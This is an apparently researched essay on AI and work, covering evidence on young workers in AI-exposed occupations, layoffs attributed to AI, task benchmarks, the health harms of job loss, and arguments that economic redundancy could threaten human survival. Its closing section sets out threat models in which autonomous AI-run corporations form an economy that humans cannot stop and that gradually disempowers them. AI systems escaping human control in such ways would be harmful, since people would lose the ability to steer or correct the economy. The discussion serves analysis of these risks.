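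Restrepo thinks that enough compute can overcome the preference for human workers. He imagines an AI therapist as good as the best in the world, available at any hour and familiar with every detail of the patient's life. He suggests that few people would insist on a human instead, and fewer would keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". This is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but much less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that people watch athletes because of the human struggle and achievement, so no amount of compute can provide an equivalent.

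Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which society might reserve for humans even when machines could do them. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and let wages keep growing. But they also suggest that such jobs might not last. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, it would become hard to defend letting humans decide people's fates. And if robots became indistinguishable from people, customers might not know whether a human or a robot was serving them.

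A preference for human work could raise wages substantially even if it covered only a small part of spending. If people in the economy of 1,000 units spent 5 per cent of their money on work that only humans could supply, wages would total 50 instead of 10. If they kept spending 5 per cent as the economy grew, wages would grow with it and the labour share would never reach zero. Keynes gave a reason to expect such demand to last when he wrote that our need for food and shelter has a limit but our wish to feel superior to others may not. If machines were cheap, having a human cook or tutor could become a way to show off.

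However, 5 per cent of spending might not provide everyone with a living. Spectator sport pays a few stars enormous sums and most athletes nothing, and horse racing supports only a small fraction of the horses that farms once did. Who did the spending would also matter. Ricardo noticed that a rich man who keeps servants employs far more people than one who spends the same money on furniture, and concluded that workers have a stake in how the rich spend their money. If most income went to the owners of compute, most people's wages would depend on whether those owners still preferred human company and service to what machines could offer.

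## Is AI making workers redundant yet?

By December 2026, AI had not made any large group of workers redundant. Unemployment in the United States was low, layoffs were rare, and most studies found little or no effect on total employment. The main exception was Americans in their early twenties. Employers were hiring them less often in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, though economists disagreed about how much of that decline AI had caused.

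### Jobs and unemployment

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its count of new jobs from 60,000 to 3,000 for September and from 165,000 to 144,000 for October. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent, or 6.9 million people, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). It was 3.6 per cent in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

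A low unemployment rate could hide redundancy, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The American labour force shrank by 178,000 in November, when 61.8 per cent of adults were working or looking for work and 59.3 per cent had a job. Both shares would fall if AI pushed people out of work for good, but they also fall when a large generation retires.

Immigration also affects how much job growth is needed to keep unemployment from rising. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker points out that job growth averaged 47,000 a month over the last three months. With net immigration near zero, he says, most estimates suggest this is enough. The same growth would have looked alarming when the labour force was expanding quickly.

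Employers are hiring few people but also laying off few. New claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown in hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

Europe showed no sign of mass redundancy in late 2025. Eurostat put euro-area unemployment at 6.3 per cent in November, close to the lowest since the euro began. In Britain, unemployment had risen to 5.1 per cent, the highest since early 2021, after the government raised employers' payroll tax. Firms in both places could buy the same AI systems, so the difference probably had more to do with local conditions than with AI.

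### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of an effect comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using scores from an earlier study in which GPT-4 rated whether a language model could greatly speed up each task. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are in the two least exposed groups.

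Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, this gap was 15 per cent.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 per cent. Total employment rose by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

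The young workers lost ground mostly because firms hired fewer of them. They became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no effect on base pay. A junior programmer who already has a job is therefore fairly safe, but a graduate looking for a first programming job has fewer openings to apply for.

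The effect of AI on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. The AI company Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude delegate a whole task or work through it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users delegated a lot. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure. Where people mostly worked with the model, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. One possible reason is that AI is good at knowledge people can write down and teach, but much worse at what they learn on the job.

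The number of jobs involved is still small. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of employment in the sample in November 2022, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11 per cent fall among those workers equals about half of one per cent of all jobs in the sample.

### Is AI the cause?

Interest rates are the most popular alternative explanation. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic started to cut back. Many of the jobs they cut, such as programming, are also highly exposed to AI.

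Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth. Young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. The gap was 17.8 points after the researchers allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

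Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and once the researchers allowed for that, the difference fell to 9.1 points. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8.0 points, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Graduates may be struggling for some reason unrelated to AI. But AI may also affect young people mainly by doing graduate work, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers found a similar difference in jobs that do not require a degree, which is evidence that education does not explain all of it.

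A general hiring freeze could also produce some of the pattern, because it affects new graduates looking for work far more than older people who already have jobs. Occupations exposed to AI often hire straight from university, so a freeze would hit their youngest workers particularly hard even if AI did not exist.

The timing also raises doubts about how much of the decline in AI-exposed jobs was caused by AI. With the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the earlier declines probably had other causes. Some of the differences between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

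The sample may also exaggerate the gap. It over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, and leaves out firms founded after 2021. The gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, trace most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to revisions of the census data. They call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause.

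AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, since the decline is steepest where people delegate work to it. But AI could account for well under half of the 19 per cent.

### Why other studies find little

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the Danish economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for effects of AI on the workers who use it. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after chatbots arrived. Earnings and hours did not change noticeably in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about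 3 per cent of their working time.

The surveys disagree with the payroll study partly because they compared workers who use AI with workers who do not, which can easily miss the people whom firms never hired. The surveys also ended in 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than those of 2026. They are good evidence that early chatbots had little effect on the people who used them, but poor evidence about the AI agents that came later.

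The Budget Lab at Yale measures how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole American labour market is changing, by calculating the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the earlier mix. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the mix should change fast, with fewer people in the occupations at greatest risk. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers' article for Brookings, reports that the mix was mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

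In June 2026 the Budget Lab again found no connection between the use of AI and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after computers arrived in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, but along similar lines. These findings are compatible with the payroll study. If a bank employs fewer junior analysts and more senior ones, its mix of occupations stays the same, and half of one per cent of jobs is easy to miss in national data.

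Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the group that should be most vulnerable to AI. They used the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate to track recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when many of them first look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

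This survey counts a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a café as employed, whereas the payroll data don't include that person among programmers. The survey also covers far fewer young graduates than ADP's records do, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment. Still, it is strong evidence that young graduates as a group are not becoming unemployable.

Few American workers say they have lost a job to AI. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov survey 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6 per cent had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI and 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. Three per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and some of them may be wrong about why they lost their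 jobs. People also cannot report losing a job that a firm never advertised.

Exposure scores identify jobs that AI could change, and some of those changes raise employment. A teacher who prepares worksheets in half the time with AI has an exposed job, but the school still needs an adult in the classroom. Software developers are also exposed, but whether their employers need fewer of them depends on how much more software customers want once it becomes cheaper, and on who checks the result.

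### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Newspapers often measure AI's effect by how many job cuts employers link to it. The American firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28 per cent of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The October figure was 1,265.

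The firm linked 142,393 job cuts to AI from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. A figure of about 87,000 that circulated earlier in the year covered only January to May. Since 2023 the firm has linked 214,218 cuts to AI.

American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so the cuts they blamed on AI come to less than 1 per cent of the total over the same period. The number of cuts blamed on AI rose in a year when announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41 per cent, from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Much of that drop came from the government, whose cuts fell by 92 per cent.

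A single company may have had a large effect on November's count. That month Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods maker based in Ohio, said it would cut the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. Employers in Ohio announced 15,790 job cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier, and consumer goods companies everywhere announced 16,807. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for most of both figures, although the cuts will be spread over several years and some may never happen.

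The count can overstate AI's role for other reasons too. Employers choose which reason to give, and investors may prefer automation to falling sales or overhiring as an explanation. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI chips and data centres, rather than because AI has taken over their work.

The count can also understate AI's role. A firm that stops recruiting juniors, lets freelancers' contracts expire or leaves posts empty when people retire has no layoffs to announce. The payroll study suggests that most of the effect so far has taken this form. A company might also blame "restructuring" for job cuts that AI made possible, to avoid bad publicity. The count is most useful as a record of what employers are willing to say in public. By late 2026, insurers and soap makers were also attributing job cuts to AI, which mainly technology firms had done before.

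### Can AI do whole pieces of paid work?

Labour-market data lag behind what AI can do, so researchers also test AI directly on paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as producing a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering drawing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and other professionals compared AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

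In the first round, the best model matched or beat the expert nearly half the time. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.2 did so in 71 per cent of comparisons in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 in 83 per cent in March 2026. Stronger models have appeared since.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, gave a very different result. It tested AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours. Human judges found that a reasonable client would have accepted the best system's work on only 2.5 per cent of projects. Many failures were mundane, such as corrupted files, missing parts or a house that looked different from one drawing to the next.

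The two results can both be right because the tests set different kinds of work. In GDPval, the AI gets a well-defined task with all the necessary files and has to produce one document, usually about a day's work for a person. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index need many pieces that fit together, often in formats such as three-dimensional models that language models handled badly in 2025. A job also includes finding out what a client wants, correcting mistakes and taking responsibility, which is a reason to discount GDPval's higher scores as a measure of how many people AI could replace. The Remote Labor Index result should be discounted too, because it describes the systems of 2025, and those of late 2026 can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

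Even when AI does much more of a task, final output may rise only a little. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared programmers' activity with the software that reached users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

Besides writing code, someone has to decide what to build, test it, approve it and find people who want it. If AI speeds up only the coding, the other steps limit the final output. As in Korinek and Suh's model, this protects workers only until AI can do those steps too. The download figure suggests another limit, since much of the new software may have no users.

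### Forecasts

Some predictions for 2026 have already failed. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the year's graduates might face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu, who quote him, found no such rise over the summer. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. American unemployment would have to more than double from its November 2026 level to reach that range, but the period he gave runs until 2030.

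The best-known official forecast comes from Germany. In November 2025, the Institute for Employment Research, which belongs to the Federal Employment Agency, and two partners published a scenario comparing a German economy that uses AI much more widely with one that does not. After 15 years, wider AI use has eliminated roughly 800,000 jobs, the figure reported in headlines, and created about as many elsewhere. Total employment is almost the same in both economies, but the one with wider AI use grows 0.8 percentage points faster each year.

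About 46 million people work in Germany, so the loss is less than 2 per cent of jobs over 15 years. A newspaper that quotes only the lost jobs misrepresents the study. But an equal number of new jobs would not help everyone, since a 58-year-old office clerk may be unable to move into one. The scenario also assumes that people will do the new work, which Harari doubts.

Economists expect a larger change if AI advances quickly. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them what would happen if progress were rapid. Their median forecast was that the share of American adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest to causes such as ageing. That would be a major change, but most adults would still be in the labour force.

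### What redundancy would look like in the data

American employers hire about 5 million people in an ordinary month, and about as many leave their jobs. A large number of lost jobs is therefore weak evidence of redundancy without data on what happens to the workers next. Records that follow individuals for years, as Denmark's do, could show whether displaced workers find other jobs, what those jobs pay, and whether they disappear in turn.

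The clearest warning would be a fall over several years in the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, while output kept growing. This age group excludes most students and pensioners. Employment also falls in a recession, but output falls with it and both later recover. If AI were the cause, job losses should also spread from young programmers to experienced ones, and then to the occupations that displaced people would normally enter. By mid-2026 the payroll data had not shown losses spreading to experienced programmers.

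Employment figures alone might not show that workers have become redundant. In Restrepo's model, everyone can have a job even though their work adds almost nothing to a vast economy. Pay would then be a better guide, especially if wages for a task fell whenever the AI that can do it became cheaper. Another would be the effect of people stopping work, which others notice within hours when nurses or train drivers go on strike in 2026.

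## What harm does losing work do?

AI has not yet made any large group of workers redundant, so the evidence on what redundancy does to people comes from mass layoffs, factory closures and the adoption of industrial robots. In the United States, losing a job has shortened many lives. But much of the damage seems to come from losing money, so it is hard to predict what would happen in a society that no longer needed most people's work but still paid them.

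### Mass layoffs and early death

Some of the best evidence comes from Pennsylvania, where steelmakers and other manufacturers cut jobs in the early 1980s. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, followed men who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's workforce fell at least 30 per cent below its peak. They matched pay records to death records up to 2006 and compared the displaced men with similar men who had not been displaced.

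In the year after displacement, the men's death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. After 20 years, their annual risk of dying was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. If the increased risk lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. Few men in either group died in any one year. Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 in every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of the others, before any adjustment for differences between the groups.

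Firms might have laid off their least healthy workers first, which would make layoffs look deadlier than they were. To check, the researchers included everyone at the shrinking firms, even the men who kept their jobs, and still found more deaths.

At first, displaced men who stayed in work earned roughly 40 per cent less than expected, and 11 years later they still earned about 15 per cent less. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower pay could explain 50 to 75 per cent of the long-run rise in deaths among displaced men, and less stable pay another 20 to 25 per cent. Being out of work probably explains much less, because the death rate also rose among men who kept earning. From 1987 onwards, it was 10 to 15 per cent higher among displaced men in general, and 7 to 9 per cent higher among those who had earned something in every year from 1980 to 1986.

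European results are mixed. Eliason and Storrie found extra deaths for up to four years among Swedish men whose workplaces had closed, but Martikainen, Maki and Jantti found none in Finland. Europeans usually keep their health insurance when they lose a job and often lose less income than Americans do.

The Pennsylvania study covers men who lost long-held jobs in a severe regional recession. AI's clearest effect so far has been on young people whom firms never hired, and a graduate who cannot find a first job may suffer quite differently from a 45-year-old steelworker who loses his. Most of the displaced men also eventually found other work, which workers could not do if AI made their labour redundant.

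### Car plants, robots and overdoses

When a large factory closes, people who never worked there can suffer too. Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, studied 112 American manufacturing counties within commuting distance of car assembly plants from 1999 to 2016. They compared the change in overdose deaths in the 29 counties where a nearby plant closed with the change in the 83 counties whose plants stayed open.

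Counties that lost a plant and those that did not had followed similar trends before the closures. Five years afterwards, the counties that had lost a plant had 8.6 more opioid deaths per 100,000 working-age adults than the others. The reported increase was 85 per cent, although 8.6 is about 72 per cent of the 12 deaths per 100,000 reported for the other counties. The increase was largest among white men aged 18 to 34, at 20.1 deaths per 100,000.

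Death certificates do not show where people worked, so nobody knows how many of the dead had lost jobs at the plants. The deaths also depended on a supply of prescription opioids and heroin, and a town where such drugs were scarce might suffer in other ways if it lost its main employer. The study is better evidence that the decline of a local industry can kill people than that AI would cause an overdose epidemic.

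Industrial robots are a closer comparison with AI, because they replace workers directly. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) estimated how automation between 1993 and 2007 affected American death rates. Places that buy robots may already be in decline, so it used variation in automation that local conditions did not cause. More robots led to more deaths among men and women aged 45 to 54, from causes including overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths per 100,000 men of that age and four more per 100,000 women, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

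Automation had a weaker effect on deaths among middle-aged men in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The difference was clearest for suicides and overdoses. The robots mostly replaced factory workers with little education, whereas AI also does the work of graduates, who tend to have more savings and better health. The results cannot show whether those advantages would protect graduates if they had no other careers to move into.

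### The village without work

The classic study of how unemployment affects daily life was done in Marienthal, a village south of Vienna. Its textile factory closed in 1930, leaving almost three-quarters of the population dependent on government support. A team of 17 researchers studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932. They kept records on 478 families, collected life histories from 62 people and asked 80 to fill in time sheets, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020).

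Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (1971) call the villagers' sudden abundance of free time "a tragic gift" in *Marienthal*, the English edition of their 1933 book. Men struggled to recall anything worth mentioning from their day. Oeser, who summarised the findings in 1939, reports that 88 of 100 men carried no watch and that people were late even for meals. They read few books or newspapers, and their political and debating clubs disappeared. Children phrased their Christmas wishes in the conditional: "If I could wish, I would like…"

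The women had lost their wages too, but Jahoda and colleagues observed that running a household, though unpaid, still filled their time. This suggests that the men suffered partly from having nothing they had to do.

Poverty makes the study hard to interpret. The villagers had little money for food, travel or hobbies, and their health deteriorated. Clavey (2019) points out in *Resiliency or Resignation* that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins. Many of the researchers were socialists, and Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, had suggested studying the village to find out whether long unemployment makes people apathetic or revolutionary. The researchers found mostly resignation, which was not the result socialists would have hoped for.

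### What people want from a job besides pay

Jacobs (2026) asks in *What is Work For?* how much people value the parts of a job that a payment cannot replace. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults for him in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, supported the survey, and Jacobs is affiliated with both the company and the University of Oxford.

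Respondents rated how important various aspects of work were to them. Jacobs then sorted 6,224 of them into four groups by what they rated highest:

- Intrinsic (33 per cent): purpose, learning or contributing to society.
- Transactional (26 per cent): pay and benefits.
- Community (23 per cent): belonging and meeting people.
- Status-driven (17 per cent): recognition from others.

The proportions were similar among rich and poor, and among office and manual workers. But about a third of the people Jacobs classified gave their top score to more than one kind of motive. He assigned each of them to whichever of those motives received top scores less often, so someone who cared equally about pay and purpose often counted as intrinsically motivated. The finding that about three-quarters of workers care most about something other than pay therefore depends partly on how he broke ties.

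Jacobs also asked workers whether they would quit their job in return for a guaranteed income, starting at 60 per cent of their current pay and rising in steps to 120 per cent. If they quit, they would keep benefits such as health care and pensions. A slight majority would leave for 80 per cent of their pay, and about three-quarters for 100 per cent. One fifth would stay even for 120 per cent. This share was 23 per cent in the intrinsic group and 14 per cent in the transactional group.

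His model compares what people have in work with what they would have outside it. In simplified notation, the payment that would leave someone no worse off is

T = M + (W − N)/α,

where M is their pay, W is the value of everything else they get from the job, N is the value of what they would do instead, and α is how much they value an extra unit of money. Suppose a librarian earns $3,000 a month, and that the company and purpose she finds at work are worth $500 a month more to her than anything she would do at home. She would need $3,500. If she would much rather look after her grandchildren, she might accept $2,500.

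On average, purpose added little to the amount people wanted for leaving. After allowing for income, occupation and other differences, the intrinsic group wanted about 2 percentage points more of their salary than the transactional group, or roughly 5 to 6 points more when Jacobs included the fifth of people who refused every offer. That fifth may be much more attached to their work, but the offers stopped at 120 per cent of salary, so the strength of their attachment is unknown.

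The offer was hypothetical, so nobody had to give up a job or live on the money. Some people might have refused because they expected a promotion, although Jacobs found that the youngest workers, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, accepted the lowest offers. Others might have accepted while planning to work elsewhere. Jacobs also asked what people would do if they lost their jobs and received a basic income, and respondents could choose several activities. In the status-driven group, 55 per cent said they would look for paid work or start a business. Among transactional workers, 79 per cent chose some kind of leisure, which Jacobs takes to mean that they would in effect retire, but 39 per cent also chose paid work or starting a business.

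### Anger and withdrawal

Displaced workers can also change a country's politics. Jacobs reviews research that links exposure to automation with support for right-wing populist parties, many of which do not promise more welfare. Jane Gingrich found that government payments had done little to prevent this. One explanation is that people resent losing their place in society, which payments don't restore.

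His own survey only partly supports this. Fear of losing one's job to AI had no clear connection with voting for right-wing or populist parties in any of the four groups. British workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more likely to believe that the political system is rigged, but pessimistic people might be more likely to believe both.

A backlash can seriously damage a democracy, but it also shows that displaced workers still have votes that politicians want. The withdrawal in Marienthal fits Harari's fear of irrelevance better, because people who have stopped reading newspapers and attending meetings are easier to ignore.

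### Would a society without work feel like unemployment?

An unemployed person usually loses income, status and a daily routine at once. AI could separate these losses. For example, if AI took everyone's jobs and the government replaced their wages, people would lose the routine but keep their income. Evidence from past unemployment would predict how people fare in such a society only if the unemployed suffered mainly from losing work itself rather than income.

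Money seems to matter more for physical health. Sullivan and von Wachter found little effect on mortality among men displaced near retirement age, who could usually draw a pension and public health insurance. Among men whose earnings in the 1970s had the same average and were equally stable, those who had spent an extra three months out of work were about 9 per cent less likely to die in any given later year. Those men still had an employer to go back to, so their time off was very different from permanent redundancy. Christopher Ruhm found that a population's death rate tends to fall in recessions, perhaps because people who keep most of their income have more time to exercise and sleep.

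Even a decent safety net does not remove all the danger of losing work. In the Netherlands, losing a job because a firm closed raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, according to *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*. The paper attributes this partly to stress and changes in lifestyle.

Retirees show that people can live without paid work and without the emptiness seen in Marienthal, but they have advantages that a redundant worker of 30 would lack. They expected to stop, many chose when, and other people regard their rest as earned. Many people who live on inherited wealth fill their time with family, sport, charity or running their estates, but they also have property and social standing, which someone living on a monthly state payment might not.

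The loss of status is the hardest of the three to predict. Part of the shame of unemployment comes from being out of work when others are not, so it might fade if hardly anyone had a job. That might not make people happy, since most people in Marienthal were jobless and they still became resigned. But they were also poor, and they lived in a country that expected men to earn a living. People in a rich society could develop other ways to earn respect, as amateur athletes and volunteers already do.

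Such a society would change N, the value of life outside the job in Jacobs's equation. A person who quits today may spend weekdays alone because their friends are at work. If their friends were free too, N could be much higher. It could also be lower for someone who needs deadlines and colleagues to get anything done. Jacobs's respondents imagined leaving their own jobs while others kept theirs, so we can't tell from the survey which effect would be larger.

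### Workers with little to fall back on

Much of the world's population, like the Bangladeshi textile workers Harari mentioned, could not count on a replacement income if they lost their jobs. A call-centre worker in India may support her parents and children on one salary. If an American client switched to AI, she could lose her income, status and routine at once, with far less help than a Pennsylvania steelworker had.

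In the Indian part of Jacobs's survey, 27 per cent of respondents named automation by AI as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade. The online sample was 77 per cent graduates and 84 per cent office workers, so it is weak evidence about farm labourers or street vendors. It is better evidence about workers in India's outsourced services, who are also likely to be educated, urban and online.

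There is less direct evidence on health outside rich countries. According to *Industrial robots and worker health in China*, greater use of industrial robots was associated with worse physical and mental health among Chinese manufacturing workers aged 20 to 35 and 45 to 60, with no clear association for those aged 36 to 44. Those workers lived in a growing economy with other jobs to move into. A country that lost many jobs and much of its export income could fare considerably worse, especially if many families were already close to subsistence.

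### Many deaths, but not extinction

In the Pennsylvania data, the annual death rate was about 1.5 per 1,000 higher among displaced men than among other men. If 100 million people lost their jobs and their death rate rose by the same amount, roughly 150,000 more of them would die each year. That would be a terrible toll, but around 60 million people die worldwide every year, and even ten times as many extra deaths would not bring humanity close to extinction.

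Harm on this scale would still be hardship, the mildest of the three grades. But the calculation assumes that people lose only part of their income and that most eventually find other work, as the Pennsylvania men did. It does not apply to people who lose their wages permanently and have no other way to get food. It also does not account for governments withdrawing the unemployment insurance and health care that reduced deaths in some American states.

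## How could economic redundancy threaten human survival?

Losing work shortens many lives, but humanity could survive mass unemployment and recover from it. Those who argue that redundancy threatens survival therefore point to further effects. They say that people without wages will lose influence over what the economy produces, that governments will have no reason to serve them, and that these people may eventually be unable to get food, land and energy. Critics accept much of this, but expect a small group of humans to gain the power that everyone else loses. Whether all of humanity could lose power depends mainly on whether AI systems do what their owners want and whether the law lets AI systems hold wealth.

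### An economy that runs without people

The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) gave an early version of the argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They thought an economy in which machines did most of the trading and consuming would be bleak, but "not yet a global threat to human survival". In their view, the danger begins when machines can keep the economy going without human help.

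In one scenario, idealistic founders set up autonomous corporations, which are companies that AI runs by itself, to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient. Other autonomous corporations move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the first ones with raw materials. Once these companies can maintain and expand themselves without people, humans have nothing to trade that the companies need, so a strike or boycott would no longer affect them.

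Critch and Krueger call such an economy "prepotent", their word for technology that humans cannot stop and that changes the world at least as much as humanity has. Nobody in their example wants to kill anyone, but a machine economy could use up or pollute what people need as a side effect of its growth. People need clean air, fresh water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines do not. People would be safe only if the leading companies provided or allowed something like welfare and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what humans produce. No single person or company would have created this economy, so nobody would have a clear duty to make it safe.

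The example shows where redundancy might lead, but says little about how a society with courts, taxes and elections would get there.

### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) tries to fill that gap by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The paper argues that a more important reason is that these institutions cannot run without people. A café chain needs baristas and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a religion needs believers. Even brutal regimes have depended on people, which limited how badly they could treat everyone before they collapsed. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

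In this account, AI could remove the dependence without any AI system seeking power. A firm hands work to AI because its competitors do. It can copy an AI system for the price of the compute, while a nurse takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human workers but not to AI. Students and employers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make worthless, which makes people even easier to replace.

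Their paper distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy and make fewer of the decisions that matter. The paper compares their position to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy grows quickly. They would be like cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

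### When wages no longer direct production

Spending works a little like voting on what the economy should produce. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because they or someone in their family works. Bakeries, schools and bus companies compete for the custom of a thousand people who have $50,000 a year each. If one person has the whole $50 million instead, they will not buy a thousand times as much bread, so the economy will produce other things.

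In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect most companies that sell to ordinary people to shrink or close as their customers run out of money. Companies that own land, energy, compute and robots would trade with each other and with governments. An owner who wanted to colonise Mars could sustain a huge economy without any ordinary customers.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that human wages will disappear but denies that humans will become poor as a group. If nobody pays AI systems wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, their owners could quickly make more copies, and competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of the compute, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could also tax the systems' earnings at more than 50 per cent. Davidson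 expects wealth to become very concentrated, but he expects humans to keep owning it.

That does little for people who own nothing. Davidson himself says that only a small fraction of people would have significant income from capital. Some of the best investments are also closed to most savers. A commenter on his essay pointed out in 2025 that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

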